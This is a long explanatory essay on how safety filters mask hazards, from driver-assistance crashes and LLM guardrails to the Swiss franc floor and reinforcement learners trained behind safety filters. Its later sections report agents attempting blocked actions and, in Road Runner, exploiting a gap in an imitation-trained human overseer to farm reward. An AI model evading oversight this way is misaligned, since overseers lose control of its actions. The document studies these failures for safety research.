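At Culver City, the Tesla averaged about 26 mph over the last three seconds, so it was roughly 35 metres from the fire truck three seconds before impact. The reference driver would have needed 19 metres to stop, or about 23 metres if the cruise control had kept accelerating the car until the brakes came on. The Tesla was also not following too closely, since it was about 3.5 seconds behind the leading vehicle just before that vehicle left the lane.

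The cut-out therefore prevented an early view of the truck but still left an attentive person enough time to stop. The system took most of that time to detect the truck. When the warning sounded, the truck was less than seven metres away, and a driver with the reference driver's reaction time would have hit it before the brakes began to act.

According to the regulation's annex, a two-second gap is enough to avoid every stopped vehicle that a cut-out reveals. This is compatible with the table, even though the stopping distance at 60 km/h is nine metres longer than the gap, because the leader takes up about five of those metres. The follower would run out of room only if the leader were within about four metres of the stopped vehicle when the leader's drift first became noticeable, and no car could swerve around the stopped vehicle from there.

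The claim is much weaker at higher speeds. The simulations behind it cover speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation's original limit, but the limit is now 130 km/h. At that speed, the follower is safe only if the leader is still at least 61 metres, or about 1.7 seconds, from the obstacle when it begins to leave. A driver making an emergency swerve can start later than that. Even at 90 km/h, the leader must be about 22 metres, or 0.9 seconds, away, and a firm swerve could clear the obstacle from closer.

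### Do the reference drivers behave like real ones?

These distances depend on the assumed reaction times, and the regulation includes a second reference driver with different reaction times. This driver anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk, decelerating at no more than 6 metres per second squared.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) reports the first test of the two models on real emergencies. The test used 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. All were cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves abruptly from the next lane into the driver's path. Every driver had braked and avoided a crash. The researchers removed the braking from the recorded motion, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each model take over. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have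 ended in a crash.

The first reference driver, which was used for the table above, braked a median of 0.5 seconds later than the real drivers and crashed in three events, all involving a vehicle that was moving sideways quickly. A real driver can respond faster to a fast swerve, but this model's delays are fixed. The second reference driver braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers and never crashed, though it sometimes responded to small sideways movements that a competent driver might reasonably ignore.

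Two-thirds of the real drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the sample was closer to average or somewhat less safe drivers than to competent and careful ones. However, they left out events in which distraction had contributed, so the drivers were mostly paying attention.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to cut-outs, and the source data contain few of them to test. The first model has the same fixed delays in both situations, so it may well react slowly in cut-outs too. If attentive people brake half a second sooner, they need 12.5 metres less at 90 km/h, or about 65 metres in total.

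The second model, however, is much less cautious in cut-outs than in cut-ins. In a cut-in it can react earlier by predicting the other vehicle's sideways path. The regulation drops that check for cut-outs, and the model cannot begin to react until the leader has drifted 0.375 metres. It then waits 0.75 seconds and brakes less hard than the first model. At its maximum braking it needs about 40 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 77 metres from 90 km/h. As a result, the two models give nearly the same results for cut-outs, although their results for cut-ins are very different.

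A reference driver that reacts too slowly makes approval easier, because regulators may class a collision as unpreventable when a careful person would have avoided it. Olleja and colleagues argue that the models need substantial improvement to remain in regulations.

### Two crashes with hands-free systems in 2024

More recent driver-assistance systems have also failed to stop for stationary vehicles. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, eight days apart, involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road. In each crash, the Ford hit a stationary vehicle that another car had just swerved around.

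In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a stopped Honda at nearly 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The crash resembled a cut-out because a Chevrolet had changed lanes sharply to avoid the Honda. However, the Chevrolet's driver estimated that five to 15 seconds passed before she saw the crash in her mirror, and the investigators concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind her. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds. He looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds before the crash, and otherwise mostly watched the central screen, where he was seeking directions to a charging station.

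The second crash, in Philadelphia, may have been a cut-out. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Hyundai Genesis swerved around two cars that had stopped in the left lane of a work zone on Interstate 95. The Ford behind it, traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, hit the stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. The Ford's driver had probably been over the legal alcohol limit and using her phone.

The car recorded only the last two seconds of what its sensors detected ahead. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, it registered a moving vehicle that was almost certainly the Genesis, already in the next lane. It registered the nearer stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. The system requested a warning during the last 0.2 seconds and never requested emergency braking, probably because the radar had detected the car but the camera had not. Because the record was short, the NTSB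 could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes or whether it had hidden the stopped cars until it was too late.

When the recording began, two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 64 metres from the nearer stopped car. It had been travelling at about 71 mph. By the stopping-distance formula, the reference driver needs about 112 metres to stop from 71 mph, a distance covered in 3.5 seconds at that speed. Without traffic in the way, the stopped cars would have been visible for about five seconds. An attentive driver at 71 mph could therefore have stopped only if the Genesis had moved aside at least 1.5 seconds before the recording began. From the speed limit of 45 mph, the reference driver needs about 56 metres, and so could have stopped even from where the recording began. These estimates assume that the driver recognises a stopped car immediately, which is harder at night, although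 at least some of the car's rear lights were probably on.

The two crashes suggest that the blocked view was only part of the problem for the automatic systems. In San Antonio the Honda was in plain view for 12 seconds, yet the Ford neither warned its driver of a collision nor braked. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current radar-and-camera systems to identify a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed.

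It would have helped a person more, and the swerve could have helped too. A sudden lane change ahead is a strong sign of danger, and the NTSB treated it as a cue in both crashes. A cut-out therefore differs from an autopilot that disconnects when the aircraft is already out of control, because the leader's departure can warn the follower before the obstacle is fully visible. But the warning is useful only to someone watching the road, and the Culver City driver saw the leader move but did not look for a reason.

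### How test bodies check for cut-outs

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, includes a cut-out in its assessment of adaptive cruise control. In its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), a large vehicle drives ahead of the test car towards a stationary dummy car and begins to change lanes, without indicating, 3.0 seconds before it would hit the dummy. The large vehicle travels at 50 km/h and the test car at 70 km/h in one run, and at 70 and 90 km/h respectively in the other. Humanetics, a maker of crash-test equipment, gives the same two test-car speeds and the same 3.0 seconds in its undated overview, *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol*.

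The 3.0 seconds is the leader's time to collision, and the test car is further back. If the test car itself had only 3.0 seconds at 90 km/h, it would have 75 metres, slightly less than the reference driver needs. If it has slowed to 70 km/h and settled one second behind a five-metre leader, it is about 83 metres from the dummy when the leader starts to change lanes. The prescribed lane change is fairly gentle, so the leader takes about 0.7 seconds to drift 0.375 metres, which leaves the test car about 69 metres. The reference driver needs 53 metres from that speed, so a careful driver should pass with about 16 metres to spare. A cruise control that accelerated towards 90 km/h once the leader had gone would lose some of that margin.

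The cruise control earns the full point if it avoids the dummy while braking at no more than about 5 metres per second squared, well below the deceleration of an emergency stop. It earns half a point if it reduces the impact speed by more than 15 km/h before the emergency brakes intervene. A second version of the test uses a stationary motorcycle off-centre in the lane.

The NTSB describes the vehicle revealed in Euro NCAP's tests as moving, but the current protocol specifies a stationary one. The confusion may come from a table in the protocol that gives the lead vehicle's speed under the heading "Target speed".

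The result has little influence on a car's overall rating. The car-to-car cut-out is worth one of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, and three of the 100 points in the matching part of the separate assisted-driving grade, according to Euro NCAP (2026). The tests also stop at 90 km/h (56 mph), far below the speeds of the two Ford crashes, and Euro NCAP has not run them on the Mach-E. In a preliminary evaluation of ten cars in 2018, it found cut-outs challenging for the systems, and several models did poorly in tests with stationary vehicles.

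A US standard will require automatic emergency braking on new cars, most of which must comply by September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. From there to about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. It also applies in the dark, so it addresses some of the weaknesses that the Ford crashes exposed. Its tests use a lead vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking, but none includes another vehicle that blocks the view of it until the last few seconds.

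## Filters that change what a downstream system receives

A leading car hides an obstacle for seconds or minutes, but a filter can hide a hazard for years because the system behind it never receives the inputs that would cause trouble. Developers usually test, monitor and tune that system on the inputs it does receive, so what they know about it depends on what the filter lets through.

If P(x) is again how often the world produces an input x, and a(x) the chance that the filter passes it, the downstream system receives x with frequency

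P(x | passed) = a(x)P(x) / P(passed)

where P(passed) is the share of all inputs that get through. Withdrawing the filter restores P(x).

### How rare a filter makes a harmful request

In a simplified example, a guardrail screens requests to a language model, and 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. The guardrail stops 99 of those and none of the harmless ones, so the model receives 9,901 requests, of which one is harmful. Switching the guardrail off would raise the harmful share to one in 100, about 99 times as high.

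| Share of harmful requests the filter stops | Harmful requests reaching the model, per 10,000 sent | Rate among requests the model receives | Increase when the filter goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 57 | 1 in 175 | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 991 | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 1 | 1 in 9,901 | 99 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1 in 99,001 | 990 times |

A 99 percent success rate is generous. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) cites an evaluation in which language models working as moderators caught as few as 43.1 percent of violations. Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who wrote the paper and work for a company that sells guardrails, call the probability that a guardrail accepts harmful content its "residual risk". They argue that reducing it always has a drawback, such as blocking more harmless content. When harmful requests are rare, removing the guardrail multiplies the harmful share of what the downstream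 system receives by roughly 1 divided by the residual risk.

In every row of the table, one in 100 unfiltered requests is harmful, so a better filter does not make the unfiltered traffic any worse. But it does leave less evidence about how the model handles harmful requests. If the company handles 10,000 requests a day, about 30 harmful ones get past a 99 percent filter in a month. Even if those 30 were typical and the model handled them all safely, that record would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent. At that rate, the model would fail nine or ten times a day without the filter.

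Tuning has the same problem. If developers tune the model on 100,000 requests from its own log, the sample contains about ten harmful ones, compared with 1,000 in the same number of unfiltered requests. The model therefore gets very little training in refusing the requests the filter normally stops.

### Why the model's logs cannot fill the gap

The 30 harmful requests that get through in a month are probably not typical, because something about them got them past the filter. Suppose that 90 of every 100 harmful requests are blatant and 10 are ambiguous, and that the filter stops all the blatant ones and 9 of the ambiguous ones. Then every harmful request in the model's log is ambiguous.

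If the model would mishandle 5 percent of blatant requests and 60 percent of ambiguous ones, its log shows a failure rate of 60 percent, but the rate across all harmful requests is 10.5 percent. If it would mishandle 30 percent of blatant requests and 5 percent of ambiguous ones, the log shows 5 percent, but the true rate is 27.5 percent. The log can make the model look much worse or much better than it is, and an engineer who has only the log cannot tell which.

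Statisticians can often correct for this kind of selection. If a request that got through had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, they count it ten times. But this method fails for requests that had no chance, and filters commonly block some requests every time. Two of the three kinds of guardrail that Kuamr and colleagues describe compare a risk score with a fixed threshold, so a given piece of content either always passes or never does. Nobody can observe how the model would handle content that never passes without testing the model with the filter off.

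The filter's own log is more useful because it records how many requests the filter blocked. That count measures the filter's correction effort, and so how much harmful traffic is arriving. The log cannot show how the model would have responded to those requests, because the model never ran on them. But a guardrail that screens outputs acts after the model has responded, so an operator who keeps the rejected outputs has a record of the model's failures.

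### Who produces a guarded system's refusals

In a system with a guardrail, the guardrail can block a harmful request, or the model can decline it because of its own training. Published safety results usually count both kinds of refusal together. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates them.

The guardrail's refusals are simple to separate from the model's. When the guardrail in the researchers' tests blocked a request, it returned a fixed refusal message without passing the request to the model, so each refusal came from only one of the two. The researchers counted the guardrail's blocks by searching the stored responses for that exact message. They then had another language model judge which of the remaining responses were refusals. Anyone who has kept the responses from an earlier test can do the same without rerunning it.

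One guardrail was tested in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful requests at a time. The test settings differed in how much of the harmful content the guardrail could read.

| Guardrail's coverage | Guardrail's blocks per 100 | Model's refusals per 100 | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
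| What a deployed guardrail would receive | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| Extra information from the evaluators | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An ordinary results table would describe all three settings identically. In the middle setting, the model received 70 to 72 requests and refused between 47 and 63 percent of them. In the last, the filter let only two requests in 100 reach the model, far too few to show how it handles harmful requests. That setting cannot occur in deployment, because a real guardrail would not have the extra information.

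A model's own refusals can also hide a weakness in the guardrail. In a comparison on InternVL3-8B, the system refused all 100 harmful requests with one guardrail and 91 with another. The first guardrail blocked 99 of them. The second could not read the harmful content and blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. The weakness was obvious with Pixtral-12B, which refused such requests much less often. It gave harmful answers to 60 percent of them with no guardrail, 59 and 61 percent with two guardrails that could not read the harmful content, and 2 percent with one that could.

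Zhang and colleagues caution that the guardrail's share describes the refusals a system produces and does not measure the harm prevented. In the middle setting, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 requests in 100, but harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20 in 100 compared with unguarded models, and the smallest of those falls could have been chance. Many of the blocked requests would evidently have led to no harm anyway. The comparison with the unguarded model is therefore more useful to an operator deciding whether to remove a guardrail. The exact numbers apply to this guardrail and these models, though the researchers confirmed the pattern in 20 further test conditions.

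### Websites that bypassed their filter

On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare led some websites to operate without a filter they had long relied on. Cloudflare handles traffic between websites and their visitors, and estimates that about a fifth of websites use its services. Its web application firewall blocks common kinds of attack before they reach a site.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to its Bot Management module, which is part of the filtering. A database change had doubled the size of a file the module used, and the software failed. Sites behind Cloudflare went offline, and several prominent ones bypassed it for about eight hours to stay available, according to Aaron Turner of IANS Research (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2025).

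Turner suggested that some developers might have neglected protections in their own code because Cloudflare was stopping the attacks that would have exposed the weakness. One company he was working with recorded a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to work out how many were malicious. The formula describes this situation, but Turner also expected attackers to notice that a site had dropped its protection and to launch new attacks. When harmful inputs come from people who can observe the filter, withdrawing it may raise P(x) for those inputs as well as let them through.

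The evidence for hidden weaknesses here is one expert's informed guess. Krebs on Security does not identify a site that attackers broke into during those hours, and a large increase in traffic does not show that any attack succeeded.

### Models fitted to another model's mistakes

A model trained on another component's output absorbs that component's effects, so fixing a fault upstream can cause problems downstream. Sculley, Holt and colleagues described several versions of this problem from their experience at Google in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

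One version is the correction cascade. A team has a model for one task and needs a model for a slightly different task, so it trains a second model to make a small correction to the first one's output. Others may then add corrections to the correction. Suppose the first model underestimates delivery times by ten minutes and the second learns to add ten. The combined estimate is right, and customers see no sign of the error. If engineers then fix the first model, the estimate becomes ten minutes too long because the second model still adds ten.

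Sculley and colleagues call the result an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend training the original model to handle both tasks, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes a similar problem in an image-captioning system. One component listed the objects in a picture and another wrote a sentence about them. When researchers corrected the list by removing a nonexistent computer and marking the real objects as certain, the caption got worse. It now mentioned a person wearing glasses, probably because the language component rated that as more plausible than a teddy bear wearing them.

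Retraining the second model would fix the delivery estimates, because the model would learn to add nothing. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough. They studied a system like one a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images and others use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new version of the depth model reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers retrained the car detectors on its output, but one detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. The drop was small, but a second detector's score fell by about as much.

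The new depth model had a lower average error because it was more accurate within 20 metres, but most of the cars to be detected were further away, where it was less accurate.

The pedestrian results had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved, but one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The researchers had trained it on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new depth model raised the detector's score from 30.53 to 34.20. Removing them was also a form of filtering, which improved the measured result but left the detector with no training on people further away.

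Wu and colleagues also constructed a case in which two upstream models make opposite errors that hide each other, because a downstream model combines the models' outputs into perfect predictions. Fixing one upstream model removes information the downstream model needs, and retraining cannot restore it. The case is artificial, but the researchers expect similar dependence between real models that predict related things, such as whether someone will click on an advertisement and whether they will buy the product.

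### The Swiss franc's floor against the euro

People who estimate financial risk from past prices also depend on whatever has shaped those prices. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by offering to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. The bank was compensating, as an autopilot does, but it also filtered the record of exchange rates. While it held this limit, the record contained no large, sudden rises in the franc, which were the hazard.

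The bank ended the floor without warning on 15 January 2015. Its chairman said that the floor was no longer justified because the euro's fall against the dollar had also weakened the franc (Jordan, 2015, *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*). Three months later, he added that holding it would have required interventions "of rapidly increasing magnitude" (Jordan, 2015, *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*).

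*Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, a Bank of England study by Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017), reconstructs the day from individual trades. The euro fell below 1.20 francs 47 seconds after the announcement. Within 20 minutes it had reached 0.85, a 41 percent rise in the franc. It then settled near 1.05, and the franc ended the day 14 percent higher. Dealers, who normally stand ready to trade with clients, did little of this trading in those first 20 minutes, so a second group of intermediaries had in effect withdrawn at the same moment. The researchers link the overshoot to the dealers' behavior.

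The day's rise was 23 standard deviations, measured against daily changes over the previous eight years. A rise that large should practically never happen, but Cielinska and colleagues point out that the floor had artificially lowered the standard deviation.

Days after the announcement, Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, ran the exchange rate through the standard models that banks used. One common output is value-at-risk, here the loss a holding should exceed on only one day in 100. For a holding of €1,000, two models that put most weight on recent days estimated €1.59 and €1.71 for 15 January, according to the accompanying data (Models and Risk, *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, 2015). The actual move was 15.55 percent on the European Central Bank's daily rates, more than 90 times either estimate.

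The estimates had also been moving in the wrong direction. The value-at-risk estimate from one of the two models was €1.93 on 6 January and fell every day until the bank removed the floor, because the exchange rate was hardly moving. In the same two weeks, by Jordan's account, the euro was weakening and the bank had to intervene more and more to hold the floor.

A method that looked back over 500 trading days, all of them with the floor in place, gave €6.82. Looking back over 1,000 days, to a period before the floor, gave €14.04. That was still only about an eleventh of the actual move, so the missing data explain only part of the failure. Danielsson attributes the jump to the gap between the floor and what the market considered the franc's fair value. That gap had built up behind the floor, as the leak in the tank did behind the controller, and removing the floor released it. Removing a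 guardrail is different because it brings back the ordinary mix of requests.

The models then erred in the other direction. By 19 January, the estimate had risen from €1.71 to €123.48. Danielsson argues that this vastly overstated the risk, because the gap had closed and could not close again. Some increase was reasonable, since Cielinska and colleagues found that the market remained more volatile in the following weeks than it had been under the floor.

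The danger was at least partly visible in the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on future exchange rates. Hertrich and Zimmermann (2017), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, used these prices to estimate the chance that the floor would break, and their estimate rose to about 50 percent shortly before it broke. Funke, Loermann and Moessner (2017), in *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015*, used a different method and found a milder loss of confidence. They concluded that the decision to end the floor surprised the market.

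Three days before the bank ended the floor, its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, called it the "cornerstone" of monetary policy. According to the Risk.net article *SNB’s Danthine*, he later said it had been "absolutely certain" that the bank would end the floor, and called market participants narrow-minded for treating the jump as unpredictable. Option traders could at least estimate how long the bank would keep intervening, but the risk models used only past exchange rates, which held steady as long as the bank intervened.

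## Learning behind a safety filter or a human who blocks mistakes

The banks' risk models learned from exchange rates that the Swiss National Bank was holding steady. A reinforcement learner behind a safety filter similarly learns from results that the filter has altered. When the filter replaces an unsafe action, the learner credits its own proposal with the replacement's reward, so the unsafe proposal can look as good as a safe one.

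### What the learner's record leaves out

Suppose a robot earns one point for each metre it moves towards a goal beside a wall. It is so close to the wall that it would collide at any speed above 0.5 metres a second, so the filter cuts faster proposals to 0.5. If the robot proposes 2 metres a second, it moves half a metre in the next second and earns half a point.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, set out what many learning algorithms store after such a step:

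(x, u, f(x, u_safe), R(x, u_safe))

Here x is the robot's state, u is the action it proposed and u_safe is the filter's correction. The last two entries, the next state and the reward, both result from the correction. The robot therefore records that a proposal of 2 metres a second led to safe progress and half a point.

Proposals of 1, 2 and 10 metres a second would all have the same outcome. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The learner can't tell from the outcomes which proposal was closest to being safe. If high speed has worked well in open space, the learner may come to favour it near the wall too.

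A developer can store the corrected action instead of the proposed one. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends this because otherwise the learner attributes outcomes to actions that didn't produce them. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for storing the proposed action. Many of these learners have an actor, which proposes actions, and a critic, which estimates how good they are. If the critic trains only on corrected actions, the actor has to rely on the critic's estimates for unsafe proposals the critic has never seen. Under either method, the data contain no collisions.

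The filter also keeps the robot out of the places where it would most need experience. Once the filter is removed, a robot that goes slightly too fast ends up closer to the wall than it ever was in training, and it has never practised getting away from there.

### Penalising the agent for being corrected

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use the square of the difference between the proposed and corrected actions:

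R′ = R − α‖u − u_safe‖²

The weight α sets how much a correction costs. In the robot's case, the penalty separates proposals that previously looked identical.

| Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | Reward with no penalty | Reward with α = 0.1 | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | −1.75 |

The agent now learns partly from how much correction its actions need. A fixed penalty for every correction would give the agent less information, because it would be the same whether the agent was going slightly too fast or much too fast. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than agents trained with fixed penalties or none.

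The penalty's weight strongly affects whether it prevents dependence on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, to fly a figure eight. A perfect flight would score 250, and the scores below exclude the penalties.

| Penalty weight α | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
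| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With the filter on, the four drones perform similarly, and a developer choosing by score would pick the one with α = 1, which scores slightly higher than the others. That drone loses 85 percent of its score when the filter is removed. For comparison, a drone trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 222 when tested without the filter.

Heavier penalties reduced the number of violations once the filter was off, but even the heavily penalised drones broke some of the limits on position, speed and angle. This was partly because the figure eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone that followed it perfectly would have broken the position limit.

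### A 2026 test with the filter removed

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, wanted to train robots behind a filter and then run them without it. In their hardest simulated task, three robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side through four obstacles. During training, a central filter adjusts the robots' actions to prevent collisions. The researchers then tested several training methods with the filter off, each over 300 episodes (attempts at the task).

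| Training method, all behind the filter | Episodes with a collision | Robots reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Standard algorithm with penalties | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Learning from executed actions and copying the filter near collisions | 0% | 93.4% |

Robots trained with the standard algorithm went straight to their goals and hit things on the way. Penalizing both corrections and approaches to obstacles more than halved the collisions, but the robots then reached few goals, even with the filter on. Every route through a crowded crossing goes near something.

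Training robots to copy the filter makes up for their missing experience near the wall. The researchers generated artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the robots to do the same, without putting any robot in those situations. Adding this step to the standard algorithm also brought collisions down to zero, so the artificial situations seem to have mattered more than which action was stored. With 16 robots in the arena, those that had learned only from executed actions collided in every episode, while those also trained to copy the filter collided in 7 percent of episodes.

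Gadipudi and colleagues also proved that small errors in copying the filter do not build up. Let h be a robot's distance from the edge of the safety margin around an obstacle, negative inside the margin. The filter allows h to shrink by at most kh metres a second, so a robot must slow down as it gets closer. Suppose an unfiltered robot exceeds this limit by at most ν metres a second. Then h never falls below −ν/k, because at that point the limit requires the robot to back away at speed ν, and a robot that falls short of this by at most ν comes no closer. With k = 2 per second and a margin of 10 centimetres, the robot could exceed the limit indefinitely by anything less than 0.2 metres a second without colliding.

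This proof covers robots whose velocity the learner sets directly. The robots in the table have momentum, so the researchers relied mainly on tests to assess their safety. The best-performing version, in which each robot senses only its surroundings, had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. That result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 600 episodes. In 17 of 18 flights with real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

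The comparison did not include robots trained without a filter from the start, so some of the 98.3 percent may be due to the difficulty of the task rather than the filter's effect on learning.

### Sudden and gradual removal

Two older studies did include agents that had never had a filter, and they reached different conclusions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) used six small simulated tasks in which the agent has incomplete information, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. The filter removes unsafe options before the agent chooses, so the agent's record contains no false outcomes, but also no information about the blocked actions.

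The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Some had no filter and some had one throughout. For others, the researchers removed the filter after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. These agents kept learning, and unsafe actions could now bring bad rewards.

| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
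| No filter | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent filter | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The published caption describes these numbers as violations per episode, but it also states that an agent can have at most one violation per episode, which rules out a number like 3,153. The numbers make sense as totals over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. On that reading, the agents with no filter violated the safety rules in 63 percent of their training episodes. It is less clear how many episodes the "after" column covers. If it also covers 5,000, the rates after learning are about 20 percent with no filter, 10 percent after sudden removal and 0.1 percent after gradual removal.

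Sudden removal exposed the agents to the hazard. All 1,867 violations must have come in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47 percent. But agents that had never had a filter did worse. They would have had 2,153 violations in the last 4,000 episodes even if all of their first 1,000 had ended in one.

The 27 violations during gradual removal make that approach look better than it was, because the filter was still blocking some unsafe actions for part of that time. The five violations after the filter was gone are better evidence, and they are a hundredth of the number after sudden removal. This is probably because the agents met the hazard only occasionally at first and could learn from each encounter before losing the rest of the protection.

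In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found that training with a safety filter made agents perform worse without it. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake towards apples and tries not to crash. The filter blocked moves that carried too high a risk of a crash in the near future. In two of the conditions, the agent also lost 100 points for every blocked move, the same penalty as for losing a game. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with the filter and 1,000 without it.

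| Training | Wins without the filter | Wins with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 |
| Strict filter, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict filter with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient filter with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The best agent has only 19 more wins than the worst with the filter on, but 172 more without it. The agent that wins most often with the filter comes third when it is removed.

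The penalties narrowed the gap but did not close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent was penalized for moves that might lead to a crash later, and that these penalties may be harder to learn from than the crash itself. This agent had an incentive to cut off its opponent, which is risky. A more cautious agent showed the same pattern, though a strict filter with penalties considerably reduced its crashes. The researchers concluded that an agent trained with a filter also needs one when it is used.

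The two studies conflict less than their results suggest. Carr and colleagues also expected agents to rely too much on a filter that suddenly disappeared. But their agents had 4,000 more episodes to learn from the consequences, whereas the Snake agents kept the filter until training ended and were then tested with no further learning.

The filter was also more useful for learning in Carr's tasks, where rewards were rare. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the filter it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it had some successes to learn from. In Snake, the agent with no filter learned to win 87 percent of its games, so it needed this help much less. The studies also used different learning algorithms, although Carr and colleagues report that their main findings generally held for other algorithms. Removing the Snake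 filter gradually, while the agent was still learning, would help show whether the method of removal or the task explains the different results.

### A person who blocks mistakes, and a program that imitates the person

A person can also act as the filter. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn three slowed-down Atari video games for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The agent also received a penalty for attempting one. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours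 of training.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents overseen by the Blocker never caused a catastrophe, while agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. But even in the long run, the Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 83 episodes. The Blocker stopped these attempts, so only a count of blocked actions could show how the agent would behave without it.

The researchers traced the attempts to forgetting. When they switched off learning, the attempts fell to about one in 330 episodes, and when they also made the agent always take its most probable action, there were none. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe rarely receives the penalty for it, so further training can overwrite what it learned. After the agent mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30 percent.

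This limits how much a correction penalty can achieve. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a person blocking them at first and only the penalties afterward. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games.

In Road Runner, the Blocker itself failed. The player controls a bird that runs from a coyote. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this. After 16 million frames of play, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably let this happen because the corner looked unlike the scenes in its training data. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an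 agent with no oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The first Blocker had seemed to work for a long time only because the agent had not yet found the gap, and the agent was learning from rewards that favoured finding it.

Better-behaved agents also make it harder to train a Blocker. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds to judge each frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples, which comes to about four and a half hours of work. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 frames, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

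### The case for never removing the filter

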